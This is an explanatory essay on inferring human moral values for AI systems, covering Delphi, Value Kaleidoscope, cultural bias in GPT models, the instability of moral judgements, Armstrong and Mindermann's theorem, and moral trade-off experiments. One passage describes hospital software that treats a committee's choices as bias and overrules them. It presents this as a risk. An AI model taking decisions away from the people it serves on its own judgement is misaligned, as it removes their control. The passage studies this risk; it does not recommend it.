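Ben does not think that polite praise counts as lying, and Carla thinks that some lies are fine, so each has a coherent view. The majority's answers contradict each other, because they imply that the praise is wrong, by holding that lying is always wrong and that the praise is lying, but also deny that it is wrong. A model that learned to predict the majority answer to each statement would contradict itself too, even though none of the people it learned from did. Asking more people would not help if they divided in the same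 proportions.

Jiang and colleagues defend learning from crowds by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for shared patterns, to filter out personal quirks and biases. Jiang and colleagues argue that this method is useful whether or not there are objective moral truths, because it may converge on them if they exist, and can give a representative and internally consistent picture of what people believe if morality is a human construct. They add that there is no consensus on general principles, and that scientists who programmed in their own would be imposing them on everyone else.

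This is a good answer to the worry about individual errors, which tend to cancel out in a large crowd, but it does not deal with the haircut example, where nobody made an error. In Rawls's procedure, a theorist also studies the shared judgements and formulates general principles that explain them, whereas Delphi goes straight from labelled examples to new verdicts. Someone trying to formulate such principles from the majority's answers would notice that the answers conflict.

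Jiang and colleagues also say that they are describing people's judgements, not prescribing what anyone should do. That partly answers Talat and colleagues, since a description of what most people think can be accurate even if most people are mistaken. It is a weaker defence in the ketchup example, because there Delphi was wrong about what people think. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi is inconsistent and that crowds share prejudices. They want to combine learning from examples with principles of justice, as Rawls did in his later method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgements to fit each other.

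### From one verdict to a list of considerations

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, selected 31,000 situations from the more than four million queries that people had typed into the Delphi demonstration. They asked the language model GPT-4 which values, rights and duties were relevant to each situation, rather than collecting a verdict on it. They also asked whether each value, right or duty supported the act, opposed it, or could do either depending on the context. This produced 218,000 considerations, about seven for each situation.

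They then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the results. Given a new situation, it generates 100 considerations, discards those that seem irrelevant or repeat each other, and marks each of the rest as counting for the act, against it, or either way. It can also explain how a consideration bears on the act. Crowd workers preferred the lists from the three largest versions of Kaleido to GPT-4's.

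A system like Delphi would return one verdict on telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. In the example that Sorensen and colleagues give, honesty counts against the lie, the friend's well-being counts for it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. This list of values is more informative than a verdict because it shows that values conflict and which ones are on each side. It also avoids the problem with the haircut, since it does not have to combine different people's verdicts into one.

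The list leaves out how to weigh honesty against the friend's well-being. Two people could both accept the list, yet one would tell the lie and the other would not. We also can't tell from the list what would change their minds, such as whether someone who would lie about a haircut would also lie about a novel that the friend is about to send to publishers. Kaleido does give each consideration a relevance score, but this reflects how likely the consideration is to bear on the act at all. Honesty and the friend's well-being could both score highly, and we still would not know which should prevail.

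The same is true of the kidney case. A list could separate Ruth's worry about the new organ from Daniel's view of who has the stronger claim to it. But Kaleido's list describes the case rather than any particular person, so we could not learn from it which reason was Ruth's or how many extra years of life would outweigh that reason.

### Whose judgements the text holds

What a system learns from labels depends on who supplied them. The workers who labelled ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators who took the commonsense test matched 93.9 per cent of the existing labels. This suggests wide agreement, but the test contains only cases on which the original workers agreed.

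Delphi's sources covered a broader range of subjects, but the people behind them were not much more varied. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's outlook resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who were probably over-represented among the workers. For example, it gave more importance to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. On "Aborting a baby", an early version answered "It's murder" and a later one "It's acceptable". Either answer would have misrepresented many Americans. In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59 per cent said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent said it should be illegal.

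In Value Kaleidoscope, a language model wrote the considerations and people only checked them. Three annotators unanimously approved 91 per cent of those they were shown, and rarely suggested missing ones. Sorensen and colleagues also recruited 613 people from a range of backgrounds, including marginalised groups, and found no significant differences between groups in which considerations they agreed with. But people who agree that honesty matters to a case may still disagree about how much it matters.

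General chatbots pick up moral attitudes from enormous amounts of text that nobody labelled for the purpose. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested how accurately such models describe the values of people in different countries. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer the same questions.

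The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia held these values overall, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The language of the questions does not seem to explain this. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people across nine countries in local languages, asked the models the questions in those languages, and found that they again underestimated how strongly non-Western populations held the values. The same pattern appeared with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the likely causes are cultural biases in the training text and in the later process that makes models suitable as chatbots.

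The newest of the three GPT models dates from 2024, so the results don't show how accurate the models of 2026 are. The survey was also online, so its respondents may be better educated or more globally connected than their compatriots. The researchers compared how strongly people in each country hold each value on average. A model could get all of those averages right and still be wrong about what a particular Moroccan or Canadian would do when loyalty and equality conflict.

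## Inconsistent judgements and the problem of telling values from errors

Most surveys of moral preferences ask each question only once, but many people change their answers to hard cases when researchers ask them again later. A learner then has to distinguish the answers that express a person's values from those that are errors, which it cannot do from the answers alone.

### How often people change their answers

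Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions (19 and 52 people, respectively).

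Three of the six pairs were designed to be easy and three to be controversial. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain five years and had none. Participants gave their own usual answer to the easy pairs about 99 per cent of the time. In the second study, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time for the controversial pairs. In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided people, and the figure for that pair was 90 per cent. Participants therefore departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time on pairs that divided people. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range of 10 to 18 per cent.

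These figures make people look more consistent than comparing two of their answers to the same question would. The "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often, so the measure cannot fall below 50 per cent. If someone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent, any two of their answers will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

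Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. The researchers threw out any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as a pair in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients does not seem to be the cause either, since the easy pair above differed in all five features, just like the controversial ones.

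The best predictor of whether people changed their answers was how close the two patients were by the participant's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues scored the patients by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers, and people changed their minds more often when the two scores were close. Across the controversial pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of the answers was 0.43. The fitting method may produce part of this correlation, because the researchers fitted the model's weights to the repeated answers as well as the others, and someone who splits their answers evenly will pull the two scores together. But if close cases really are the least stable, a learner will get the least reliable answers on the cases it most needs, since those cases show most precisely where a person draws the line.

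Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. To allow for this, the researchers generated artificial answers by applying one rule without error, and models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed on about 88 per cent of pairs. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. It could also have a simpler cause, because someone whose weights never changed but who sometimes answered at random would produce a similar gap.

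More surprisingly, models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But this comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which should make them more accurate than models of a single session.

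People are just as changeable about other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could save several people by sacrificing one, then asked them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and the correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.66. In the average dilemma, 14 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The fewest, 8 per cent, did so for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and give the organs to five others. The most, 20 per cent, did so for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Those who changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale.

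People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs that participants had thought the dilemmas over. They asked 241 of the same people a third time and found that the changes did not generally last. People who had changed sides once were more likely to do so again. About 16 per cent said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes of side. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change. This evidence is not decisive, since people often do not know why they changed an answer, but together it suggests that most of the changes did not come from reflection.

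Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about morality were about as stable as judgements about sacrificial dilemmas, which suggests that these dilemmas are not unusually hard to judge. A more serious worry is that people may answer an online survey more casually than they would decide a real case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some of the instability may be measurement error of this kind.

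### Answers that depend on how researchers ask

Researchers can change some moral judgements on purpose, for example by changing the language of a dilemma. People who read a dilemma in a foreign language are more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good than people who read it in their native language. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 people and found a small but stable effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person answering in a foreign language is more willing to make the sacrifice than about 59 per cent of those answering in their native language. The effect was larger, at 0.32, for personal dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. They found no reliable effect for everyday moral judgements.

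The wording can matter within one language too. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments that described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. Effects of this kind have led some philosophers to doubt that moral judgements are reliable. In six studies with 719 people, *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues) found that people's moral ranking of two acts can reverse when researchers ask for it in a different but equivalent way. This is a problem for anyone who relies on pairwise comparisons, because another format might have produced a different ranking.

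An average difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their answer, because a small effect could come from a few people who change completely or from many who change slightly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier experiments on moral framing had shown each framing to different people, and they tested four framing effects on the same people instead. A learner that models individuals needs evidence of how the same person responds to different framings.

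### Four explanations of conflicting answers

Suppose someone judges the running kidney case on ten occasions, choosing Patient A seven times and Patient B three times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers puts the chance of choosing Patient A at 0.7. It treats every answer as an independent draw from the same preferences, so the order of the answers does not affect its prediction. But the person may have given conflicting answers because of random noise, a change of mind, a difference between the cases that the researchers did not notice, or an unresolved moral conflict.

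The model assumes that the inconsistency is random noise. If this is right, the person favours Patient A but was tired or misread the details on three occasions. The model correctly infers that they favour Patient A, and more answers make its estimates of the weights more accurate. The noise makes the weights smaller, but it does not systematically distort the rates at which the person trades one feature for another, as long as it has the form the model assumes.

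If the person changed their mind, the model's prediction will be wrong. Perhaps they chose Patient B in the first three sessions, then visited a dialysis ward, decided years of life mattered more than they had thought, and chose Patient A from then on. They would now choose Patient A almost every time, but the model still puts the chance of that at 0.7. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several methods for learning from imperfect people share this weakness, because they assume a person's way of acting stays fixed.

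A designer could give recent answers more weight, but this assumes that the later view is the right one to use. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a work of economic theory, explains why the right choice depends on what caused the change. The original preferences seem right if someone gave in to temptation, while the new ones seem right if they fell ill or became a parent. A visit to a dialysis ward seems more like becoming a parent than like giving in to temptation, but a designer who sees only the answers would not know about the visit.

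Ruth may also have been consistent all along. Suppose that on three of the ten occasions the description mentioned that Patient B had been through treatment for his drinking, and the researchers left this out of the model because they thought it irrelevant. Ruth, who objects to Patient B's drinking only because it might damage the new kidney, would choose him on those three occasions and Patient A on the other seven. The model would treat her three choices of Patient B as noise. Worse, if patients who had been through treatment also tended to have more children across a larger set of cases, the model would give children some of the weight that belongs to treatment. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise, whereas adding treatment to the model's features would correct it.

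Finally, the person may see a strong case for each patient and choose according to whichever consideration they think of first. The prediction of 0.7 is then accurate, but the model represents the person as mildly preferring Patient A, as it would someone who barely cared. More answers would not reveal a settled view, because the person does not have one. They may even form a preference while answering, a possibility that *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) raises in its review of research on how people state preferences.

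The evidence on sacrificial dilemmas counts against lasting changes of mind as the main explanation for inconsistent judgements. Unnoticed differences cannot explain much either, because Boerstler and colleagues changed only the order in which they presented the repeated pairs. Noise is harder to separate from conflict, because people who are torn and people who are nearly indifferent could both answer slowly and change their answers in close cases.

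### Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

More data can support some of these explanations by showing that a change of mind lasted or that treatment made the difference. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data about what people do can by itself show which of their choices express their values.

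They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number that represents how good it is by the person's own values. The planner, p, is whatever turns those values into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The three are related by

π = p(R)

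A learner that observes only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which is like solving one equation with two unknowns.

Suppose that someone chooses Patient A in the kidney case. At least three combinations of planner and reward function fit this choice:

| Planner | Reward for choosing Patient A | Reward for choosing Patient B | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Patient A |
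| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Patient A |
| Ignores rewards and always picks Patient A | 0 | 0 | Patient A |

A system designed to act on this person's values would give the kidney to Patient A under the first combination and to Patient B under the second. Under the third, it would have no basis for choosing between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same is true of any behaviour. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. They assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help. Regret measures how far a result falls short of the best one achievable. Whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half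 of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

People with opposite values can act alike even when neither is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand who matches a confident opponent's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. For this hand of poker, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and she acts rationally in both cases.

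In moral cases, a consistent bias is a more realistic worry. The patients in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues also differed in body weight. Suppose a participant reliably favours thinner patients. She may believe that obesity is a good reason to give someone lower priority, in which case her reward function gives obesity a negative weight and her planner is accurate. Or she may believe that obesity should not count at all but have a prejudice she has not noticed, in which case her reward function gives it no weight and her planner is biased. Both explanations could predict the same answers to every pair, so asking her to compare more patients would not reveal which is true.

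### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this principle rules out strange planners. They use a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour are enough to reproduce it, since we only have to apply one to the other. So no such pair can be much simpler than the person's policy. But turning the policy into a pair that fits takes very little extra code. One way is to assume that the person would act like this whatever they valued. Another is to assume that the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for every action they take and 0 for every other action. On this second account,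 someone who chooses Patient B only when tired makes no mistake, because they value giving the kidney to Patient B when they are tired. Neither explanation is useful to a designer, although both are close to the simplest possible.

A sensible explanation must contain more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate values from errors here, we would need to know how strong the effect was for each person and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We cannot work out this division from the policy, so the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the useless ones.

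They offer this last claim as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation, but their argument does not depend entirely on it. They prove that if a planner and reward function fit someone's behaviour, then reversing both gives another pair that fits and is about equally simple. So even if the sensible explanation were very simple, we could not use Occam's razor to tell it apart from one that gives the person exactly the opposite values. These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign need only short programs. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which the right answer had the shortest program.

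We learn what other people value all the time, and we often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. These assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, concern which values a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Gabriel used the same distinction to argue that people's values do not settle what is right. The problem here arises earlier, because we cannot determine what people value from their behaviour alone.

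The Bradley-Terry model already makes the normative assumption that people choose an option more often when they value it more. This rules out the anti-rational planner, but it also makes the model treat every consistent bias as a value. The model would therefore represent the participant who favours thinner patients as believing that obesity should count against a patient, whether or not she believes this.

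### Modelling known biases

One response is to build particular biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of a reward by

1 / (1 + kd)

where d is the delay before the reward arrives and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and we measure delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But if the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

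Evans and colleagues imagine someone who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. This person did not foresee the temptation. Someone else with the same preferences might foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop. A standard model would have trouble with both, since neither person goes straight to where they end up eating.

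Their program considers many possible people, each with a combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness. For each one, it calculates how likely that person would be to take the observed path. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is how probable that kind of person was before the program saw any actions. The program infers from the path of the person who gave in that they either act very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, they must prefer the café to the doughnut shop, since they set off towards it, but not by much, since they gave in. A program that models the right bias can therefore learn more from a mistake than from a rational choice, because walking straight to the café would not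 reveal how strong the person's preference was. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites later work that also found that modelling people's irrationality can improve inferences about what they want.

In another test, a person visited the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. A model that does not account for temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought the same. The margin of error for the judges was seven percentage points, so it is unclear whether most people would agree. Because the person was fictional and had no real preferences, the researchers used human opinion as the standard. A good match therefore shows that the program's assumptions are similar to ours, but not that they are correct. The researchers call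 for an alternative standard.

The same approach could help with moral judgements. Suppose Ruth falsely believes that most heavy drinkers start drinking again after a transplant. A model that represented this belief separately from her values could predict that she would choose Patient B if she learned the facts, whereas a model that represented only her choices would treat her dislike of drinkers as fixed. To separate her belief from her values, researchers would have to ask her about cases in which the risk of relapse varied, or ask her what she believes.

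Effects of presentation are harder to interpret. Suppose a respondent's weight for each daily drink is −0.5 when the drinks appear at the top of the patient's description and −0.3 when they appear lower down. Researchers can estimate both weights by shuffling the order of the features, as Boerstler and colleagues did, but even precise estimates don't show which is the person's real weight. Seeing the drinks first may make the respondent exaggerate their importance, in which case −0.3 is right, or the respondent may neglect facts lower down the list, in which case −0.5 is right.

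Simpler corrections can also discount good data. Some methods assign a single expected level of rationality to all the answers people give in a situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues that, when a bias is common in a situation, such a method gives less weight to every answer, including those from people who avoided it.

Researchers could also intervene instead of only observing. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale, and proposes changing the environment to distinguish them. With kidney patients, researchers could change where one fact appears on the page and see whether the answer changes. This helps if they already have a short list of possible biases and want to know which one is affecting the answers. Armstrong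 and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because they assumed that the learner knew how the person would behave in every situation, including any that an experimenter might create.

### Stating normative assumptions

The other response is to state the normative assumptions openly, so that anyone who disagrees with one can say so. A designer might assume, for example, that the order of the facts should make no difference, that choices based on false beliefs are errors, and that people usually do what they value unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The last assumption would exclude two planners in the table above, the anti-rational one and the one that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest, but they do not provide such a set.

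Some assumptions are easy to accept, such as that a patient's claim to a kidney doesn't depend on whether the page lists drinking first or third. The foreign-language effect is harder to interpret. Someone who thinks emotion distorts moral judgement might trust the answers people give in a foreign language, if they are calmer when they use it, while someone who thinks horror at killing a person is a proper response to a moral fact might trust the native-language answers. Zhu and colleagues can say how large the difference is, but not which answers contain the error.

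A designer could let each person decide which of their own answers were mistakes. Nobody else would then impose a standard on them, but these decisions may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their view after hearing an argument. They also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Asking people to identify their errors may still be useful, but we would need a reason to trust their second opinion more than their first.

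These assumptions also affect when a system should defer to people. A system that treats a choice as an error has a reason to overrule it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system designed to satisfy an imperfectly rational person's preferences could often do better by taking the decision away from them. Suppose that hospital software classified a committee's sympathy for parents as a bias. It might overrule the committee whenever a patient had children, on the grounds that this served the committee's own values. If the sympathy was one of those values, the software would be making the sort of mistake its designers wanted to prevent.

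Evidence about how people reach their decisions can make such mistakes less likely. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the player's thoughts as a computer program. If the program estimated the odds from the cards and matched the bet when she was likely to win, we would conclude that she wanted money. If it analysed her opponent's behaviour and matched the bet when she was likely to lose, we would conclude that she wanted him. This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to learn for a human brain.

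Interviews are a rough substitute, because people such as Ruth and Daniel can give reasons that their choices do not reveal. But the designer has to assume that people report their real reasons, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that people often have poor insight into their own decisions. Experiments can partly check this assumption by varying one consideration at a time and seeing whether people's judgements change in line with their stated reasons.

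## How the mind weighs conflicting moral values

People often don't know how they reached a moral judgement, so psychologists test theories of moral judgement with experiments as well as interviews. Two theories differ over what happens when a person's values conflict. In psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, an emotional reaction against harming someone competes with a calculation of costs and benefits. Guzmán and colleagues instead propose a moral trade-off system, which weighs the values against each other and finds the option that feels most right overall.

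The best design for a learner that models how people settle conflicts depends on which theory is correct. If Greene is right, the learner mainly has to predict whether emotion or calculation will prevail in a given case. If Guzmán and colleagues are right, it has to estimate how much weight the person gives each value and which facts would change those weights.

### Emotion against calculation

Greene's model began with a puzzle about a runaway trolley. People object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley than to flipping a switch that diverts it, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

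Greene's explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotion, while the thought of flipping a switch does not. He calls the judgement that pushing is wrong deontological, because it reflects a concern for duties and rights. The judgement that pushing is right is utilitarian, because it aims at the greater good. As *Moral judgment as information processing* summarises the model, intuitive emotional responses mainly drive deontological judgements, while controlled reasoning supports utilitarian ones. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that these are two separate claims. Even if emotion produces deontological judgements, utilitarian judgements might be just as automatic.

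Guzmán and colleagues focus on another idea, which Cushman and Greene proposed in 2012. When we want two things that conflict, we can usually give up a little of one for a little of the other. For example, someone looking for a flat might pay slightly more rent for a slightly shorter journey to work. Cushman and Greene suggested that moral dilemmas feel intractable because we experience the prohibition on harm as an absolute demand, which we cannot weigh against the number of lives at stake. If so, no compromise should ever feel right, since it would still involve killing someone and would not save as many people as possible.

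Cushman and Greene called this idea speculative and said that someone should test it. The usual trolley cases and the kidney case don't help test it, because each offers only two extreme options.

### A system for making trade-offs

Guzmán and colleagues argue that our ancestors often faced conflicts in which a compromise would have served them better than fully satisfying one value and neglecting the other. They therefore expect natural selection to have produced a mental system for finding good compromises. This evolutionary explanation does not establish whether we should trust such a system.

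Their fisherman, who is wondering whether to steal food for his sick brother, shows what such a system would have to do. He may feel that he should take all of his neighbour's fish if his brother is close to death, but none if his brother only has a cold. The severity of the illness changes what stealing would achieve, while other facts change how much each person's welfare counts. For example, if the fisherman was generous to his neighbour last week and she has been stingy in return, he may feel entitled to more of her fish.

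Guzmán and colleagues divide the work between three subsystems:

- **MV** (for moral values) assigns weights to the conflicting values and builds a rightness function, v(x, β). Here x is a possible solution, such as taking three fish, and β is a list of numbers that includes the weights. The higher the value of v, the more right the solution feels. The function covers every solution the person can conceive of, including ones that are not available, such as curing the brother without taking any fish.
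- **FS** (for feasible set) works out which solutions are available. In this case, every fish that the brother gets is one that the neighbour loses.
- **MAX** searches the available solutions for the one with the highest value of v.

The fisherman is aware only that taking three fish feels right. Guzmán and colleagues compare this to vision, where we see an object without being aware of how our brain identified it. Once he reaches a judgement, the rightness function and the feasible set fade from memory. Conscious reasoning can still affect the outcome, because an argument may change how he understands the situation and therefore the weights. He may also act against his judgement, for instance by taking a fourth fish because he is hungry.

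This division could explain how Ruth's and Daniel's objections to Patient B's drinking differ. Ruth's objection is about what the transplant would achieve, so learning about his treatment would change her feasible set but could leave her weights the same. Daniel's is about the weights, which might change if he learned that nobody had warned Patient B.

A rightness function is a utility function, like the score u(x) that researchers fit to choices between kidney patients. The standard method fits one set of weights to all of a person's answers, but Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a new function for each situation.

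### The war dilemma

To test their theory, Guzmán and colleagues asked people to imagine that country A is certain to win a war against country B, whose rulers started it against the will of its civilians. If A fights only B's army, 6 million soldiers will die, half from each side. Nearly all are young men who were forced to join. A can shorten the war by bombing B's cities. If it kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also compromise by killing fewer civilians, which will save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

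Let c be the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. The available solutions then lie on the line

s = 6 − 1.5c

Participants saw five options, which the researchers had rounded to the nearest million:

| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed | Civilians spared (c) | Soldiers saved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
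| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The top row is the deontological extreme, since A kills no civilians. The bottom row is the utilitarian extreme, since it has the fewest deaths. Choosing any of the other three rows is a compromise judgement.

In 2016, the researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online and paid them a dollar each for about 15 minutes. The participants judged 21 scenarios, in which between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes. In every scenario, participants had to choose the option that *felt* morally right, even if they thought a different one was right.

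Each participant went through the 21 scenarios twice, once under each of two descriptions of the war, or frames. In the baseline frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war (for 845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (for 900).

Seventy-one per cent of participants made a compromise judgement in at least one frame. Of those who compromised in a given frame, 85 per cent did so at least three times, and they chose an intermediate option 58 per cent of the time when one was available. If these had been careless clicks by people who meant to choose an extreme, most of them would have compromised only once or twice.

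Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. In every scenario, they were on average most willing to bomb civilians who had supported the war, and least willing when the soldiers had volunteered. Individuals mostly followed the same pattern, and 69 per cent never chose more deaths for a group when its members were unwilling than when they were willing.

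These results are hard to reconcile with an absolute prohibition on killing civilians. But they do not yet show that people weighed lives systematically, because someone could choose a different compromise each time for no particular reason.

### Testing the choices for consistency

Guzmán and colleagues used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences (GARP) to test whether a series of choices could come from maximising one function. Two of their scenarios show how people can fail this test.

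In one scenario, a participant can spare 3 million civilians and save no soldiers, written as (3, 0), or choose (2, 2), (1, 4) or (0, 6). If she chooses (2, 2) when she could have chosen (0, 6), then (2, 2) must seem at least as right to her as (0, 6).

The next scenario is the one in the table above, and this time she chooses (0, 6). She could have chosen (2, 3), so (0, 6) must seem at least as right to her as (2, 3). But (2, 3) is better than (2, 2), since it spares as many civilians and saves a million more soldiers. If we write ≿ for "at least as right as" and ≻ for "more right than", her choices imply

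(2, 2) ≿ (0, 6) ≿ (2, 3) ≻ (2, 2)

Together, the two choices imply that (2, 2) is more right than itself. No rightness function that always favours saving more people could produce both, so they violate GARP.

Contradictions can also run through a longer chain of scenarios, and one chain can count as many violations. In Guzmán and colleagues' example, three choices create a loop of five solutions, which counts as 15 violations. A person could make at most 152 violations across the 21 scenarios.

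The test has to rely on an assumption about what people value, in this case that saving more of one group is better if the other group loses nothing. Without such an assumption, no series of choices could fail the test, because a person who found every solution equally right could choose anything. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge this. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about values and errors has a similar basis, though few people would reject this test's assumption.

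Guzmán and colleagues compared the participants with several kinds of simulated people. The figures below are for the baseline frame:

| Group | Never violated GARP | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromise judgements | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent, apart from one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated: respond only to incentives | about 0% | 45 |
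| Simulated: choose at random | about 0% | 61 |

To simulate people who respond only to incentives, the researchers drew each of a simulated person's 21 answers separately from a randomly chosen participant. As a group, the simulated people saved more soldiers when each civilian death saved more, as the real participants did. But each simulated person's answers often contradicted one another because they came from many different people. The comparison suggests that real participants each applied their own stable standard across the scenarios.

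The participants who compromised are the most informative. Someone who always spares every civilian cannot violate GARP, and neither can someone who always saves every soldier. It is also consistent to switch between the extremes at a fixed threshold. For example, a person with the rightness function

v = 0.75c + 0.25s

would kill the civilians only if each death saved more than three soldiers. Greene's model could perhaps explain this pattern too, if the emotion prevails below the threshold and the calculation above it.

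Guzmán and colleagues tested whether the dual-process model could also explain consistent compromises. They simulated people who chose consistently between the extremes and compromised only by accident, as often as the real participants had. In the baseline frame, 62 per cent of these simulated people made seven or fewer violations, compared with 92 per cent of the participants who compromised. The gap was widest among people who compromised six or seven times, the range in which a random responder would make the most violations. In this group, 27 per cent of the simulated people made seven or fewer, compared with 90 per cent of participants.

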